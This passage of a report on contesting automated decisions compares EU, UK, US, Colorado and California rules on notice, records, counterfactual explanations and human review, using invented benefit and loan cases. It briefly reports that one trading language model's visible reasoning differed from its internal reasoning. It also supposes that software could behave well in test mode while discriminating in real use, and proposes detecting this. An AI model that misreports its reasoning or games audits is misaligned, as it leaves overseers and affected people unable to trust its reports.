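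Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. In an earlier Dutch case brought by drivers, Uber argued that employees had reviewed the activity its software had flagged as possible fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2023 because it considered the employees' role little more than symbolic. That ruling concerned other drivers and doesn't decide Uber's current appeal, but a company that makes the same argument again will need better records of what its reviewers did.

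A driver whom Uber deactivated in 2018 waited eight years for the regulator's decision. The fine does not compensate drivers, who have to claim any lost income separately.

### The AI Act and the digital omnibus

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 misses. Under Article 86 of the Act, people can ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person made the final choice. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring and public benefits. The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to reconsider the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already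 provide a right to an explanation.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks whether products are safe. The authority takes complaints into account when it plans its inspections, but it has no duty to remedy the complainant's own case. Someone who has received a wrong decision should therefore appeal as well as complain under Article 85.

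In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a set of amendments known as the "digital omnibus". The main duties for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary. These include human oversight, record-keeping and the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using such a system.

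The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, and the general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands. Articles 85 and 86 belong to Chapter IX, so on a plain reading they already apply. However, Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules start. It would be unwise to build a scheme around that argument. A deployer that can't yet explain its decisions has a year to learn how, and explaining them now does little harm to one that already can.

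The penalty for breaching Article 86 is also uncertain. The provision that sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, as the EU adopted it in 2024, doesn't list Article 86 among the duties it covers, which leaves the penalty largely to national law. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, nevertheless mentions those fines.

A separate part of the omnibus would amend the GDPR, but it isn't law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The rewrite would also have let a company call such a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from being a prohibition. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the governments' first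 draft appears to have dropped the change. Negotiators were still revising the text in May (Council of the European Union, *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus*, 2026), so the existing Article 22 is still the version for deployers to work from.

Britain has already made a similar change through its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general ban with a general permission, except for decisions that use sensitive data. The deployer must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Joan's agency wouldn't need a special reason to automate the stop, but it would have to give her those safeguards. Brazil gives people a right to have a solely automated decision reviewed, but since 2019 its law hasn't required a human reviewer, so a deployer there may be able to use a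 second program to decide an appeal.

### American credit law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its oldest relevant rules cover credit, and they apply whether a person or a program made the decision.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally answer a completed application within 30 days. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that gives the specific main reasons or explains how to obtain them. When the refusal is based on a low score, the lender must name what lowered it, such as a short credit history, even if a model with thousands of inputs produced the score. "You did not reach our minimum score" isn't a sufficient reason.

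The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a deployer relies on a report from a consumer reporting agency. These agencies include credit bureaus and can include companies that screen tenants and job applicants. A deployer that decides against someone because of a report must give them a notice that names the agency and says they can get a free copy of the report and dispute it. An employer must also send the applicant the report before turning them down, which gives them a chance to point out errors, such as a criminal record that belongs to someone else.

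When someone disputes an entry, the agency must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and must correct or delete whatever it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. This puts the burden of verifying the entry on the agency. If Joan's wages had come from such a report and she had disputed them, the agency would have had to remove the other woman's £700 unless it could confirm that the money was Joan's.

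These laws work well for correcting false facts, but neither Act obliges the lender to decide again once the record is right, so the applicant has to reapply. Neither gives a right to human review. People can, however, sue over many breaches of these Acts, which they can't do under any of the newer state laws described next.

### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the legislature left out risk-management programmes, impact assessments, a duty of reasonable care and some of the detailed disclosures. The remaining requirements are mostly about notice, correction and review.

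The Act covers software that "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The Act can still apply when a person makes the final decision.

The deployer's duties follow in order:

1. Before it uses the software, it gives people clear notice. A prominent public notice near the point of contact is enough.
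2. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it describes the decision and the software's role in plain language, explains the person's rights, and offers a simple way to ask for more. On request it must name the software and its developer and identify the types and sources of personal data.
3. If the person asks, it explains how to obtain and correct the data it used.
4. It also offers "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".
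5. It keeps the records that prove compliance for at least three years.

The right to correction doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores. Someone who disputes one of these has to rely on human review, which a deployer may refuse if it can show that the review would be commercially unreasonable.

The Act does not cover content moderation or activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention. It treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's existing rules on algorithms, and it exempts much of health care. Its employment provisions concern relationships between employers and employees. A Colorado driver in a position like that of the French Uber drivers would probably have no claim under the Act if the company treated her as a contractor or had acted on a suspicion of fraud. The Act lists public benefits among its subjects, but it defines a deployer as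 "a person doing business in Colorado", and a benefits agency may argue that it does not fit that definition.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act. If a violation can be fixed, he generally has to give the company 60 days to fix it, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030. For the first year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position.

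Colorado's detailed rules are not final. The attorney general must adopt them by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. The timetable in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a deadline of 23 September 2026 for a revised draft, but the latest draft is dated 6 October, and the public hearing took place on 26 October. The Act does not make its start date conditional on the rules being ready, although Davis Polk describes it that way. Deployers should therefore assume that the Act's duties start on 1 January even if the rules are late.

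### California's two laws

California's new privacy regulations start on the same day as Colorado's Act but cover fewer systems. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply only to businesses that earn more than about $28 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make over half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. They cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or health care, but only when software replaces human decision-making. A business with enough human involvement in these decisions is therefore outside the regulations.

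A covered business must give people a fuller notice than Colorado requires, no later than when it collects their data. The notice must explain how the software works, what data affect the output, and how people can opt out. The business must then either let people opt out and decide about them by another process, or let them appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. It doesn't have to offer either option if it uses the software only to assess ability for hiring or admission, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A similar exception covers allocating work and pay. People can also ask how the software processed their data and what output it gave.

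For dismissals, California has added the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which draws on law firms' summaries, an employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the output of an automated system. If the employer relies primarily on such output, a human reviewer must first corroborate it with other material, such as personnel records, the worker's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading. Afterwards the worker gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the data.

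An earlier version of this law would also have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems were in use. The governor vetoed it in 2025, partly because of its notice requirements, and the new law requires notice only after the decision.

The table sets these duties side by side. Online platforms in the EU also have separate duties on appeals under the Digital Services Act.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law | Colorado SB 26-189 | California privacy regulations | California SB 947 |
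|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | All sectors | Most listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | Credit, and other decisions that rely on consumer reports | Seven areas, including jobs, lending, insurance and benefits | Five areas, larger businesses only | Discipline and dismissal of employees |
| **Trigger** | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | Significant decision based on the system's output | Refusal or worse terms, by person or program | Output materially influences an adverse decision | Software replaces human decision-making | Employer relies primarily on the output |
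| **Notice** | Use of automation, its logic and its consequences | Explanation on request | Main reasons, or how to obtain them, usually within 30 days | General notice before use, specific notice within 30 days after | Detailed notice before use, more on request | Written notice afterwards |
| **Correction** | Inaccurate personal data, under Article 16 | None of its own | Free investigation of disputed reports, usually within 30 days | Personal data, but not scores or predictions | General right in the state's privacy law | Employer may not use an output that its reviewer rejects |
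| **Human review** | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions | None | None | On request, if commercially reasonable | Appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out | Before the employer acts |
| **Exceptions** | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent | Critical infrastructure, and limits in EU or national law | Dispute rights need a consumer report | Fraud prevention, much of health care, many insurers | Some tools for hiring, admission, work allocation and pay | Employers that don't rely primarily on the output |
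| **Enforcement** | Fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, and court claims | Regulators, with penalties largely in national law | Regulators, and private suits for many breaches | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to put things right | State privacy agency and attorney general | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, up to $500 per violation |

None of the laws in the table would help the carer, because they only let people question a record, an explanation or a particular decision. To challenge the sixteen-hour rule itself, she would need discrimination law or a case like the one the four mothers brought over Universal Credit.

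### How much a person has to do

Suppose the clerk who approved stopping Joan's payment handled 300 cases in two hours (invented figures). That is 24 seconds a case, enough time to read a name and press a button.

In the EU this would very likely count as a solely automated decision. The EU's data protection regulators adopted guidelines in 2018 that require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Regulators would look at what the clerk did in practice. She may have had the authority to change the decision, but nobody can weigh a payroll record against other evidence in 24 seconds.

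California's privacy regulations set a similar test in three parts. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. SB 947 has a stricter evidence requirement, because the reviewer must corroborate the output. A clerk who checked Joan's £1,600 against the payroll match would not have corroborated it, because that match produced the figure.

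A business that passes the test in the GDPR or California's privacy regulations escapes the duties attached to automated decisions, so it has a motive to add a signature and change nothing else. The scholar Ben Wagner called the result "quasi-automation" in 2019, as SmarterArticles recounts. The law already gives deployers a reason to log which documents each reviewer opened, how long the case took and how often the reviewer disagreed with the software. Without such a log, a company will have trouble proving that a person reviewed the decision.

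Colorado's law reduces this incentive. A law like it would still cover Joan's case as long as the output affected the outcome, and she could request a meaningful human review afterwards. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to override the decision. They must also understand the main factors behind the output, consider the available primary evidence (which for Joan would include her payslips), and not "default to the system output".

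Under the draft rules, deployers can still argue at the earlier stage that an output did not influence a decision. The first version, from August 2026, offered two tests for deciding this, both starting from a presumption that it had. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, judged that the presumption would be easier to rebut under the second test, which the October draft adopted. Under that draft, a deployer can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

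### Objections from both sides

Most of the current argument is about Colorado's draft rules. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, has asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or failing that a grace period or staged dates (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw answers that this promise isn't binding and that the office hasn't estimated the cost of compliance. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the timing and conflicts with existing laws.

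The complaint about timing is fair when it comes to the details. The October draft would require a deployer to name each source of personal data, including individual data brokers, and in some cases to list within fifteen days every third party that holds relevant data. A company can't set that up in the few days between a final rule and New Year. But the complaint doesn't apply to the duties to notify people, correct data and offer a review, which have been in the Act since May.

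Crenshaw also objects to the presumption of influence, which arises when a decision-maker has seen the software's output and the decision agrees with it. A careful reviewer who reaches the same answer independently will trigger the presumption, and this will happen more often the more accurate the software is. This is true, but the deployer can rebut the presumption with records of the reviewer's own work. Without the presumption, the person affected would have to prove what the reviewer was thinking, using documents that only the deployer holds.

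Employers in California raise a similar complaint about cost. Danielle Ochs, an employment lawyer quoted by SmarterArticles, objected to "10 hoops you have to jump through per tool". Neither side has much evidence of what these duties cost in practice, because the main ones haven't taken effect.

Consumer groups think the Colorado draft is too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups told the October hearing that deployers could use several provisions to evade responsibility. The Act gives them grounds for worry, because it lets deployers argue that human review isn't commercially reasonable. People also can't sue under the Act if the attorney general, whose office gets less than half an extra post, doesn't take up their complaint. SB 947 has the same limit on private suits, and at $500 per violation a large employer might find it cheaper to pay the penalty for a single unlawful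 dismissal than to investigate it properly.

In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people need to know the grounds of a decision before they can raise a useful objection to it. Colorado's Act requires the deployer to describe the decision and the software's role and, on request, to identify the types and sources of data. But a notice could do all of that and tell Joan that the agency used "payroll records from employers", without mentioning the £700. She would then have no reason to suspect that the figure was there, even though she had a right to correct it.

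## Giving people notice, reasons and evidence

Joan would see the mistake at once if the agency's letter listed £700 from a bakery where she has never worked. A usable notice has six parts, shown here with the letter Joan's agency might send.

| Part of the notice | Joan's letter |
|---|---|
| The decision and when it takes effect | "We have not paid your £500 benefit for April." |
| What software did, and what people did | "A program matched payroll records to your name and stopped the payment. A member of staff approved this without checking the records." |
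| The data and their sources | "Payroll records show £900 from your employer on 30 April and £700 from Hill Bakery on 12 April." |
| The decisive ground | "This makes your income for April £1,600." |
| The rule | "To receive the benefit, you must earn less than £1,200 in the month." |
| How to object, and by when | "If anything here is wrong, write, phone or visit us by 14 June and tell us what happened. You don't need to name a legal ground." |

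The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that the department revised in October, is a detailed official model. Under the August text, a deployer that relied on a score must disclose the score and the data behind it, for example to a tenant who has to pay a double deposit because software rated the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100. A deployer that relied on an inference, such as an applicant's social position guessed from job history and address, must disclose both the inference and the data. Deployers must also send the notice by two channels if they have them, in the language they normally use with that person.

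The draft rejects "internal standards or policies" as a reason but accepts "credit score and length of employment", which is still too vague to dispute. Kerry Thornhill's comment for Contestability suggests a more specific kind of reason. An applicant who learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience, against a minimum of twelve, can question the count, the minimum or how the employer applied it. Notices should therefore state each decisive figure alongside the threshold it failed to meet.

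Some deployers won't be able to accurately explain the main reasons for an outcome with the software they have. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, being unable to do so would breach the proposed Colorado rules. It makes sense for deployers to have a vendor produce reasons for a few test cases before they sign the contract.

Government agencies have long had to give reasons for decisions that people made. *Designing for Contestation* explains that in Australia, a person with standing to appeal can ask for a statement of the agency's findings of fact, the evidence for them and its reasons. It is also good practice there to warn people before an adverse decision and let them respond. A warning in April would have let Joan point out the bakery wages before she missed her rent. A deployer should skip this step only when waiting would do harm, for instance when a hijacked account is sending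 out scams.

The instructions for objecting deserve as much care as the reasons for the decision. In Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, which the same paper describes, some said a platform had told them they could appeal but not how.

### The record behind the letter

The agency can write Joan's letter only if it saved the details when it made the decision. For April, it should have kept:

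- **Inputs:** a copy of both wage entries, with their dates and sources and the name match that linked them to Joan.
- **Software:** the version of the matching program and of the coded benefit rules, with their settings.
- **Threshold:** £1,200.
- **Output:** an income of £1,600 and an instruction to stop the payment.
- **Human actions:** who approved the stop, which documents she opened and how long she took.
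- **Notice:** the letter and the date on which the agency sent it.

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) describes a similar record that includes the threshold, because a reviewer needs to reconstruct the policy in force at the time as well as the score. Suppose a bank refuses someone with a score of 0.85 when its threshold is 0.9, and later lowers the threshold to 0.8. A reviewer who has only the score and the current threshold would think the bank had broken its own rule.

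A record of one decision also has to link to records of how the system was developed. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises work by Cobbe, Lee and Singh. They divide automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask what a deployer should record at each stage. In the version of Joan's case with the payday bug, the April record would show that the program sorted wages by date of arrival, but only the design files could show who had chosen that method and on what authority.

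The agency can't reliably rebuild any of this later. By June, its payroll data and matching software may have changed. The clerk approved several hundred stops together and won't remember Joan's.

A language model can give different answers to the same question. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading programs, points out that an auditor who replays a decision and gets a new answer can't tell whether chance, a changed model or changed data caused the difference. The record therefore has to include the model's version and configuration.

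Asking a model to explain a decision afterwards is no substitute for keeping a record of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes replaying a decision on its recorded inputs from asking a model to invent a rationale. Reasons that a model gives at the time can also mislead. In Alpha Arena, a trading contest between language models, every order came with a justification, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that one model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. These examples come from programming and trading, but a benefits agency that used a language model would face the same problem.

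People also construct reasons after the event. Colorado's draft rules could require deployers to preserve evidence of independent judgement, according to the law firm Seyfarth. A note that the clerk wrote before approving the stop would be good evidence of this, and much better than one she wrote after Joan complained.

Colorado's three-year minimum for keeping records may be too short, given how long the French Uber drivers waited for a regulator's decision. A safer rule is to keep the record until the person can no longer appeal or sue, and to limit who can read it.

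### A loan refusal that came with advice

Even a complete record doesn't determine what to tell someone about a score. Huang and Grote note that the standard answer in machine learning research is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the output would have changed if certain inputs had been different, such as "we would have approved the loan if you had earned €5,000 more".

Software can turn such statements into recourse by solving an optimisation problem: find the cheapest feasible change to $x$ that moves $f(x)$ over the threshold. Here $x$ is the data on file and $f(x)$ is the score. In symbols,

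$$\min_{x' \in A(x)} c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \geq \tau,$$

where $x'$ is the changed data, $A(x)$ contains the changes that the person could really make, $c$ measures the cost of each, and $\tau$ is the pass mark.

Take an invented bank that scores loan applicants as follows:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income in €10,000s} - 3 \times \text{missed payments} + \text{years at address}$$

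Ines, an invented applicant, applies to a bank that requires a score of at least 8. She gets 6 points for her €30,000 income, loses 3 for one missed payment and gains 4 for having lived at her address for four years. Her total is 7, so the bank refuses her. Each extra €10,000 of income adds two points, so the bank advises her to earn €5,000 more and apply again.

That is only one of the changes that would get her through:

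| Change | New score | Would the search suggest it? |
|---|---|---|
| Earn €5,000 more | 8 | Yes |
| Stay at the same address for another year | 8 | Yes, if the bank counts waiting as cheap |
| Have no missed payment | 10 | No, because she can't change the past |

The bank chooses the cost function that determines which change counts as easiest. Even good advice can fail if one change affects another. If Ines has to move house for the better-paid job, her years at the address fall to zero and her new score is 7 − 3 + 0 = 4. Huang and Grote cite work by Karimi and colleagues that addresses this problem. Their method looks for the easiest set of actions rather than the nearest passing point, and it models the side effects of each action.

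Now suppose the missed payment belongs to somebody else. Ines's true score is then 6 − 0 + 4 = 10, two points above the pass mark. She needs the bank to correct her file and reverse its decision. The advice to earn more is useless to her and may do harm. If she takes a second job and passes when she reapplies, the bank won't learn of its error and the false entry will stay on her file.

The search was bound to hide the mistake from Ines because it considered only changes she could make. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so the search excluded the one comparison that would have alerted her. Huang and Grote find a similar mismatch in discrimination cases. People need advice about things they can change, but evidence of discrimination usually involves characteristics they can't easily change, such as race or age.

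They also describe an invented mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the error, but she might not receive that one. They propose asking applicants to confirm the data on file. If the bank had shown Ines an entry reading "missed payments: 1", with the lender and date, she could have told it straight away that the debt wasn't hers.

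### What standard explanations can prove

Ines's bank had a false input. Other decisions are wrong because the model itself is poor, and explanation methods have limits there too. Freiesleben and colleagues tested three common methods mathematically and found that each can reveal an error somewhere near a person's case without showing that the person's own decision was wrong.

A counterfactual explanation can conflict with the intuition that similar people should get the same answer. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant who earns €30,000 that it would have accepted an otherwise identical applicant who earns €30,050. If the two deserve the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the acceptance rather than the refusal. Any fixed cutoff also creates pairs like this, so finding one does little to show that either decision was wrong.

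LIME, another method, varies the inputs slightly around a person's data and fits a simple linear model to the results. It might show that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. Such an odd result would suggest that the model's estimates are off for some inputs close to the applicant's, but perhaps by too little to change anyone's decision. A third method, Anchors, searches for a few facts that are nearly always enough to produce the same decision in similar cases. If those facts lead to refusal where common sense would approve, the model is wrong about some similar applicants, though not necessarily about this one.

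All three results assume that the person's intuition is correct and that the explanation is sound. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) reviews reasons to doubt that the explanation is sound. Small changes in someone's data can produce a different counterfactual, and a dishonest developer can train a model so that its counterfactuals are unstable. The paper proposes attaching a card to each explanation that describes what the explanation can and can't guarantee.

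Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal, one of which is a wrong input. They recommend "what-if" access, which lets people run the model on a limited number of altered inputs. Ines would enter zero missed payments and see a score of 10. With proof that the debt belonged to somebody else, she would have a complete case.

The model's output may also not reflect important evidence. If software flags a student for cheating, the student can produce drafts and a version history that the software didn't use. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a model makes the best possible use of its data, more information can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. But software usually can't process handwritten drafts, so someone has to read them and judge how much they matter.

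The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as a random starting number, and different choices can yield models that are equally accurate overall but produce different decisions for some individuals. Suppose a bank trains 100 of these models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 accept her. Either 70 or 30 of the models are wrong about her, depending on which decision is correct given her data, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

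A split like that is a good reason for a person to review the file, but it doesn't show that the applicant should get the loan. It wouldn't have helped Ines, because all 100 models would have used the same false entry.

Counterfactuals are most useful in discrimination cases. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs and failed the employers' personality tests. To argue that he had lost the jobs because of the tests, he needed to know that a better result would have got him an interview. Huang and Grote add that he also had to connect the result to his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work, which his past job reports helped him do.

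People also need the right comparison to detect discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, and an employer who chooses which comparisons to disclose can leave out the one that reveals discrimination. Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to query the model themselves, with help from a case worker who knows which questions are worth asking.

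Huang and Grote require less of the evidence than Freiesleben and colleagues do. For Huang and Grote, information supports a challenge if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing the decision. A deployer needs both standards. A strange counterfactual should get someone's case reviewed, at least where a review takes few resources, and the reviewer can then look for the stronger evidence needed to reverse the decision.

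### A right to test the decision

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that explanation and contestation have different functions. An explanation tells someone why the organisation decided as it did. To contest the decision, they have to find out whether it was correct. Someone told only "your risk score was 0.73" can't check the calculation, compare the score with other people's or see what would change it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits a similar point to Edwards and Veale, who wrote in 2017 that an accurate account of what drove a decision isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to object.

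Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail. People may get no reasons, or reasons without evidence. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or find a forum with no clear standards. They may also win and see nothing corrected. He argues that current rules mostly address the lack of reasons.

Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Challengers who had obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without it won 1 of 11. Among those who had evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to whether they won.

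These figures can't show that access to evidence wins cases, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks strong. The coding adds to this problem because Stewart classified every case alone and counted borderline cases as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, which is easier for people with strong cases. The data are also inconsistent. One table has 11 resolved cases without access and another has 13, and a dispute over LinkedIn's salary estimates counts as a case with access in the text but without it in the appendix.

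The argument doesn't depend on the statistics. Ines can't prove that the missed payment isn't hers until she knows it is on her file, and she won't learn that from better wording in the bank's advice. But evidence isn't always enough, and all six platform cases in Stewart's collection failed after full scrutiny of the algorithms, because American law shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

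Stewart proposes "evidentiary rights" that would let people verify the data and processing, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test the system. To test it, a person would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access to a copy of the software. They could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and see the score for each. The deployer would have to use the version that made the decision for these tests, and keep its logs for three years. If the deployer had lost that version, the presumption would favour the person.

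In Stewart's invented example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old engineer a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. She can then appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference. She wouldn't win automatically, because changing the date might alter something relevant to the job. A smaller change, such as a shift of more than 15 percentile points, could also count, but Stewart offers that number only as a starting point for regulators.

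The test would help Ines less than Maria. It would show her that the missed payment changed the decision, but she would still need the lender's records to prove it wasn't hers. Many people would also struggle to think of useful tests. Stewart suggests publicly funded advisers and standard sets of tests that run on request, and concedes that most people may need professional help.

He expects moderate costs because few people would use the right. He estimates that Americans file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, among 200 million people with active credit. From such comparisons, he estimates that testing would cost a single-digit percentage of what deploying a system costs, but nobody has tried the scheme.

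### Trade secrets, gaming and other people's privacy

Companies often object that providing evidence would expose their trade secrets. The Houston school district used a private company's scores to dismiss teachers, and the company refused to release its methods. *Designing for Contestation* recounts how twelve teachers and their union then persuaded a court that the teachers couldn't meaningfully challenge their dismissals. The company's secrecy had left the district unable to defend its decisions.

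Stewart replies that testing reveals how a system behaves without disclosing its code or training data, and that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possibilities for a typical model. This is convincing for models with dozens of interacting inputs, but not for simple ones. Four well-chosen queries would reveal the whole formula of Ines's bank, one for the starting score and one for the effect of each input. A lender with such a formula could have an independent adviser run the tests. A benefits agency has less to protect, because people should be able to read its rules anyway.

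Trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a person's own data. Ines can learn that her file contains a missed payment without learning how many points it takes off her score. Colorado's August draft similarly lets developers withhold trade secrets from deployers, but they must cite the legal authority for doing so and find another way to supply the information the Act requires.

Gaming is a worry mainly when people learn which answers to fake. If Ines instead earns more because the bank told her to, she has become a better risk by the bank's own measure. Huang and Grote add that privileged applicants are usually better placed to exploit what they learn, which could widen inequality.

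Stewart points to American housing law, under which testers have posed as tenants since 1968 to detect discrimination without causing the gaming that critics feared. The comparison is helpful but limited, because those testers are looking for bias and aren't trying to rent the flat. For fraud detection, where people have strong reasons to evade the system, Stewart would delay access or give it only to licensed representatives. Even then, a deployer can usually disclose the facts it relied on, such as a person's own wages, because a fraudster would learn little from them.

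Deployers could also game the tests by programming their software to behave well in test mode and discriminate in real decisions, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests and that companies log any difference between the two modes.

Privacy limits disclosure more firmly, because the evidence may include other people's information. Repeated queries to a model can reveal sensitive information, so Huang and Grote accept a cap on queries, even though each extra query improves a person's chance of finding an error. Comparisons with similar applicants carry a related risk, which a deployer can reduce by publishing figures for groups large enough to hide individuals.

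Joan's letter has the same problem. The bakery wages belong to another woman with the same name, and the letter shows Joan where that woman works and what she earns. The agency could leave out the employer's name and show only the date, the amount and the last digits of the payroll number. Joan would still know that she had not received the payment, and staff could check the employer themselves.

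## Reviewing a contested decision

On 20 May, Joan phones the agency to say that she has never worked at a bakery. The staff member who answers logs the call, gives her a reference number and tells her when to expect an answer. He also locks the April record so nobody can overwrite it during the review, and asks what will happen if the £500 doesn't arrive. Joan has already missed May's rent, and June's is due in twelve days. The agency needs to know this to decide whether to pay her in the meantime and how soon to look at her case.

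### Whether to pause the decision

To pause a decision is to suspend its effect until the review ends. Nobody knows at that point who is right, so the deployer should compare the harm it can expect from each possible mistake. Let $q$ be the probability that the decision is wrong, $L$ the loss to the person if a wrong decision stays in force during the review, and $D$ the further damage if the deployer pauses a decision that was right. Pausing does less harm when

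$$qL > (1-q)D$$

Suppose a delivery platform suspends a courier's account on suspicion of fraud, and a review takes a week (all figures are invented). There is a 30% chance that the suspension is wrong, in which case he loses €500 of income that week. There is a 70% chance that he is committing fraud, in which case he would cost customers another €100 if he kept working. The expected harm is 0.3 × €500 = €150 if he stays suspended and 0.7 × €100 = €70 if he works. The platform should therefore reopen the account during the review, even though he is probably guilty. With these losses, lifting the suspension during the review is the better choice whenever the chance of error exceeds 100/(500 + 100), or about 17%.

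The platform can estimate $q$ from the overturn rate in similar appeals, but the estimate will be too low if its reviewers tend to miss errors. The harm may also exceed €500, since a courier who loses his flat won't get it back when the platform repays him. But if a fraudster could steal €2,000 in the week, the expected harm of leaving the account open would be €1,400, and the suspension should stand. Even then, the platform could let the courier make deliveries and hold back his earnings until the review ends. Each further week of review costs an innocent courier another €500, so a deployer that refuses to pause the suspension has to finish the review faster.

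The agency should pay Joan during the review and warn her that she may have to repay the money. If the stop was right, the agency will have overpaid £500, which it can ask her to return. If it doesn't pay her and the stop was wrong, she will fall further behind with her rent. Kerry Thornhill's comment on the Colorado rules, published by Contestability, proposes this kind of protection against avoidable harm during a review, though the state's law doesn't clearly require it.

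The agency should use the same information to order its queue, putting first the cases where another day's delay would do the most harm. Someone who can't buy medicine needs an answer today, Joan needs one before 1 June, and a person contesting a £5 reduction can usually wait. The agency shouldn't sort appeals by their chance of success, although software could do that more easily, because people with little evidence in their files would then wait longest, including those whose evidence is in the deployer's own records.

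### Looking at the case again

The agency gives Joan's appeal to a reviewer who took no part in the original decision, because the clerk who approved the stop has a reason to defend it. The reviewer needs authority to change the outcome and more information than the clerk had.

*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studied seller appeals on a large e-commerce platform, where a senior reviewer re-examines appeals that a junior reviewer has rejected. Senior reviewers often reversed a rejection because they made checks the junior reviewer had left out, such as verifying an invoice, rather than because they reasoned better about the same papers. In the test cases, successful appeals involved an average of 4.9 verification steps, and the others 2.0. But reviewers may check more when they already lean towards a reversal, so these averages don't prove that extra checks cause reversals.

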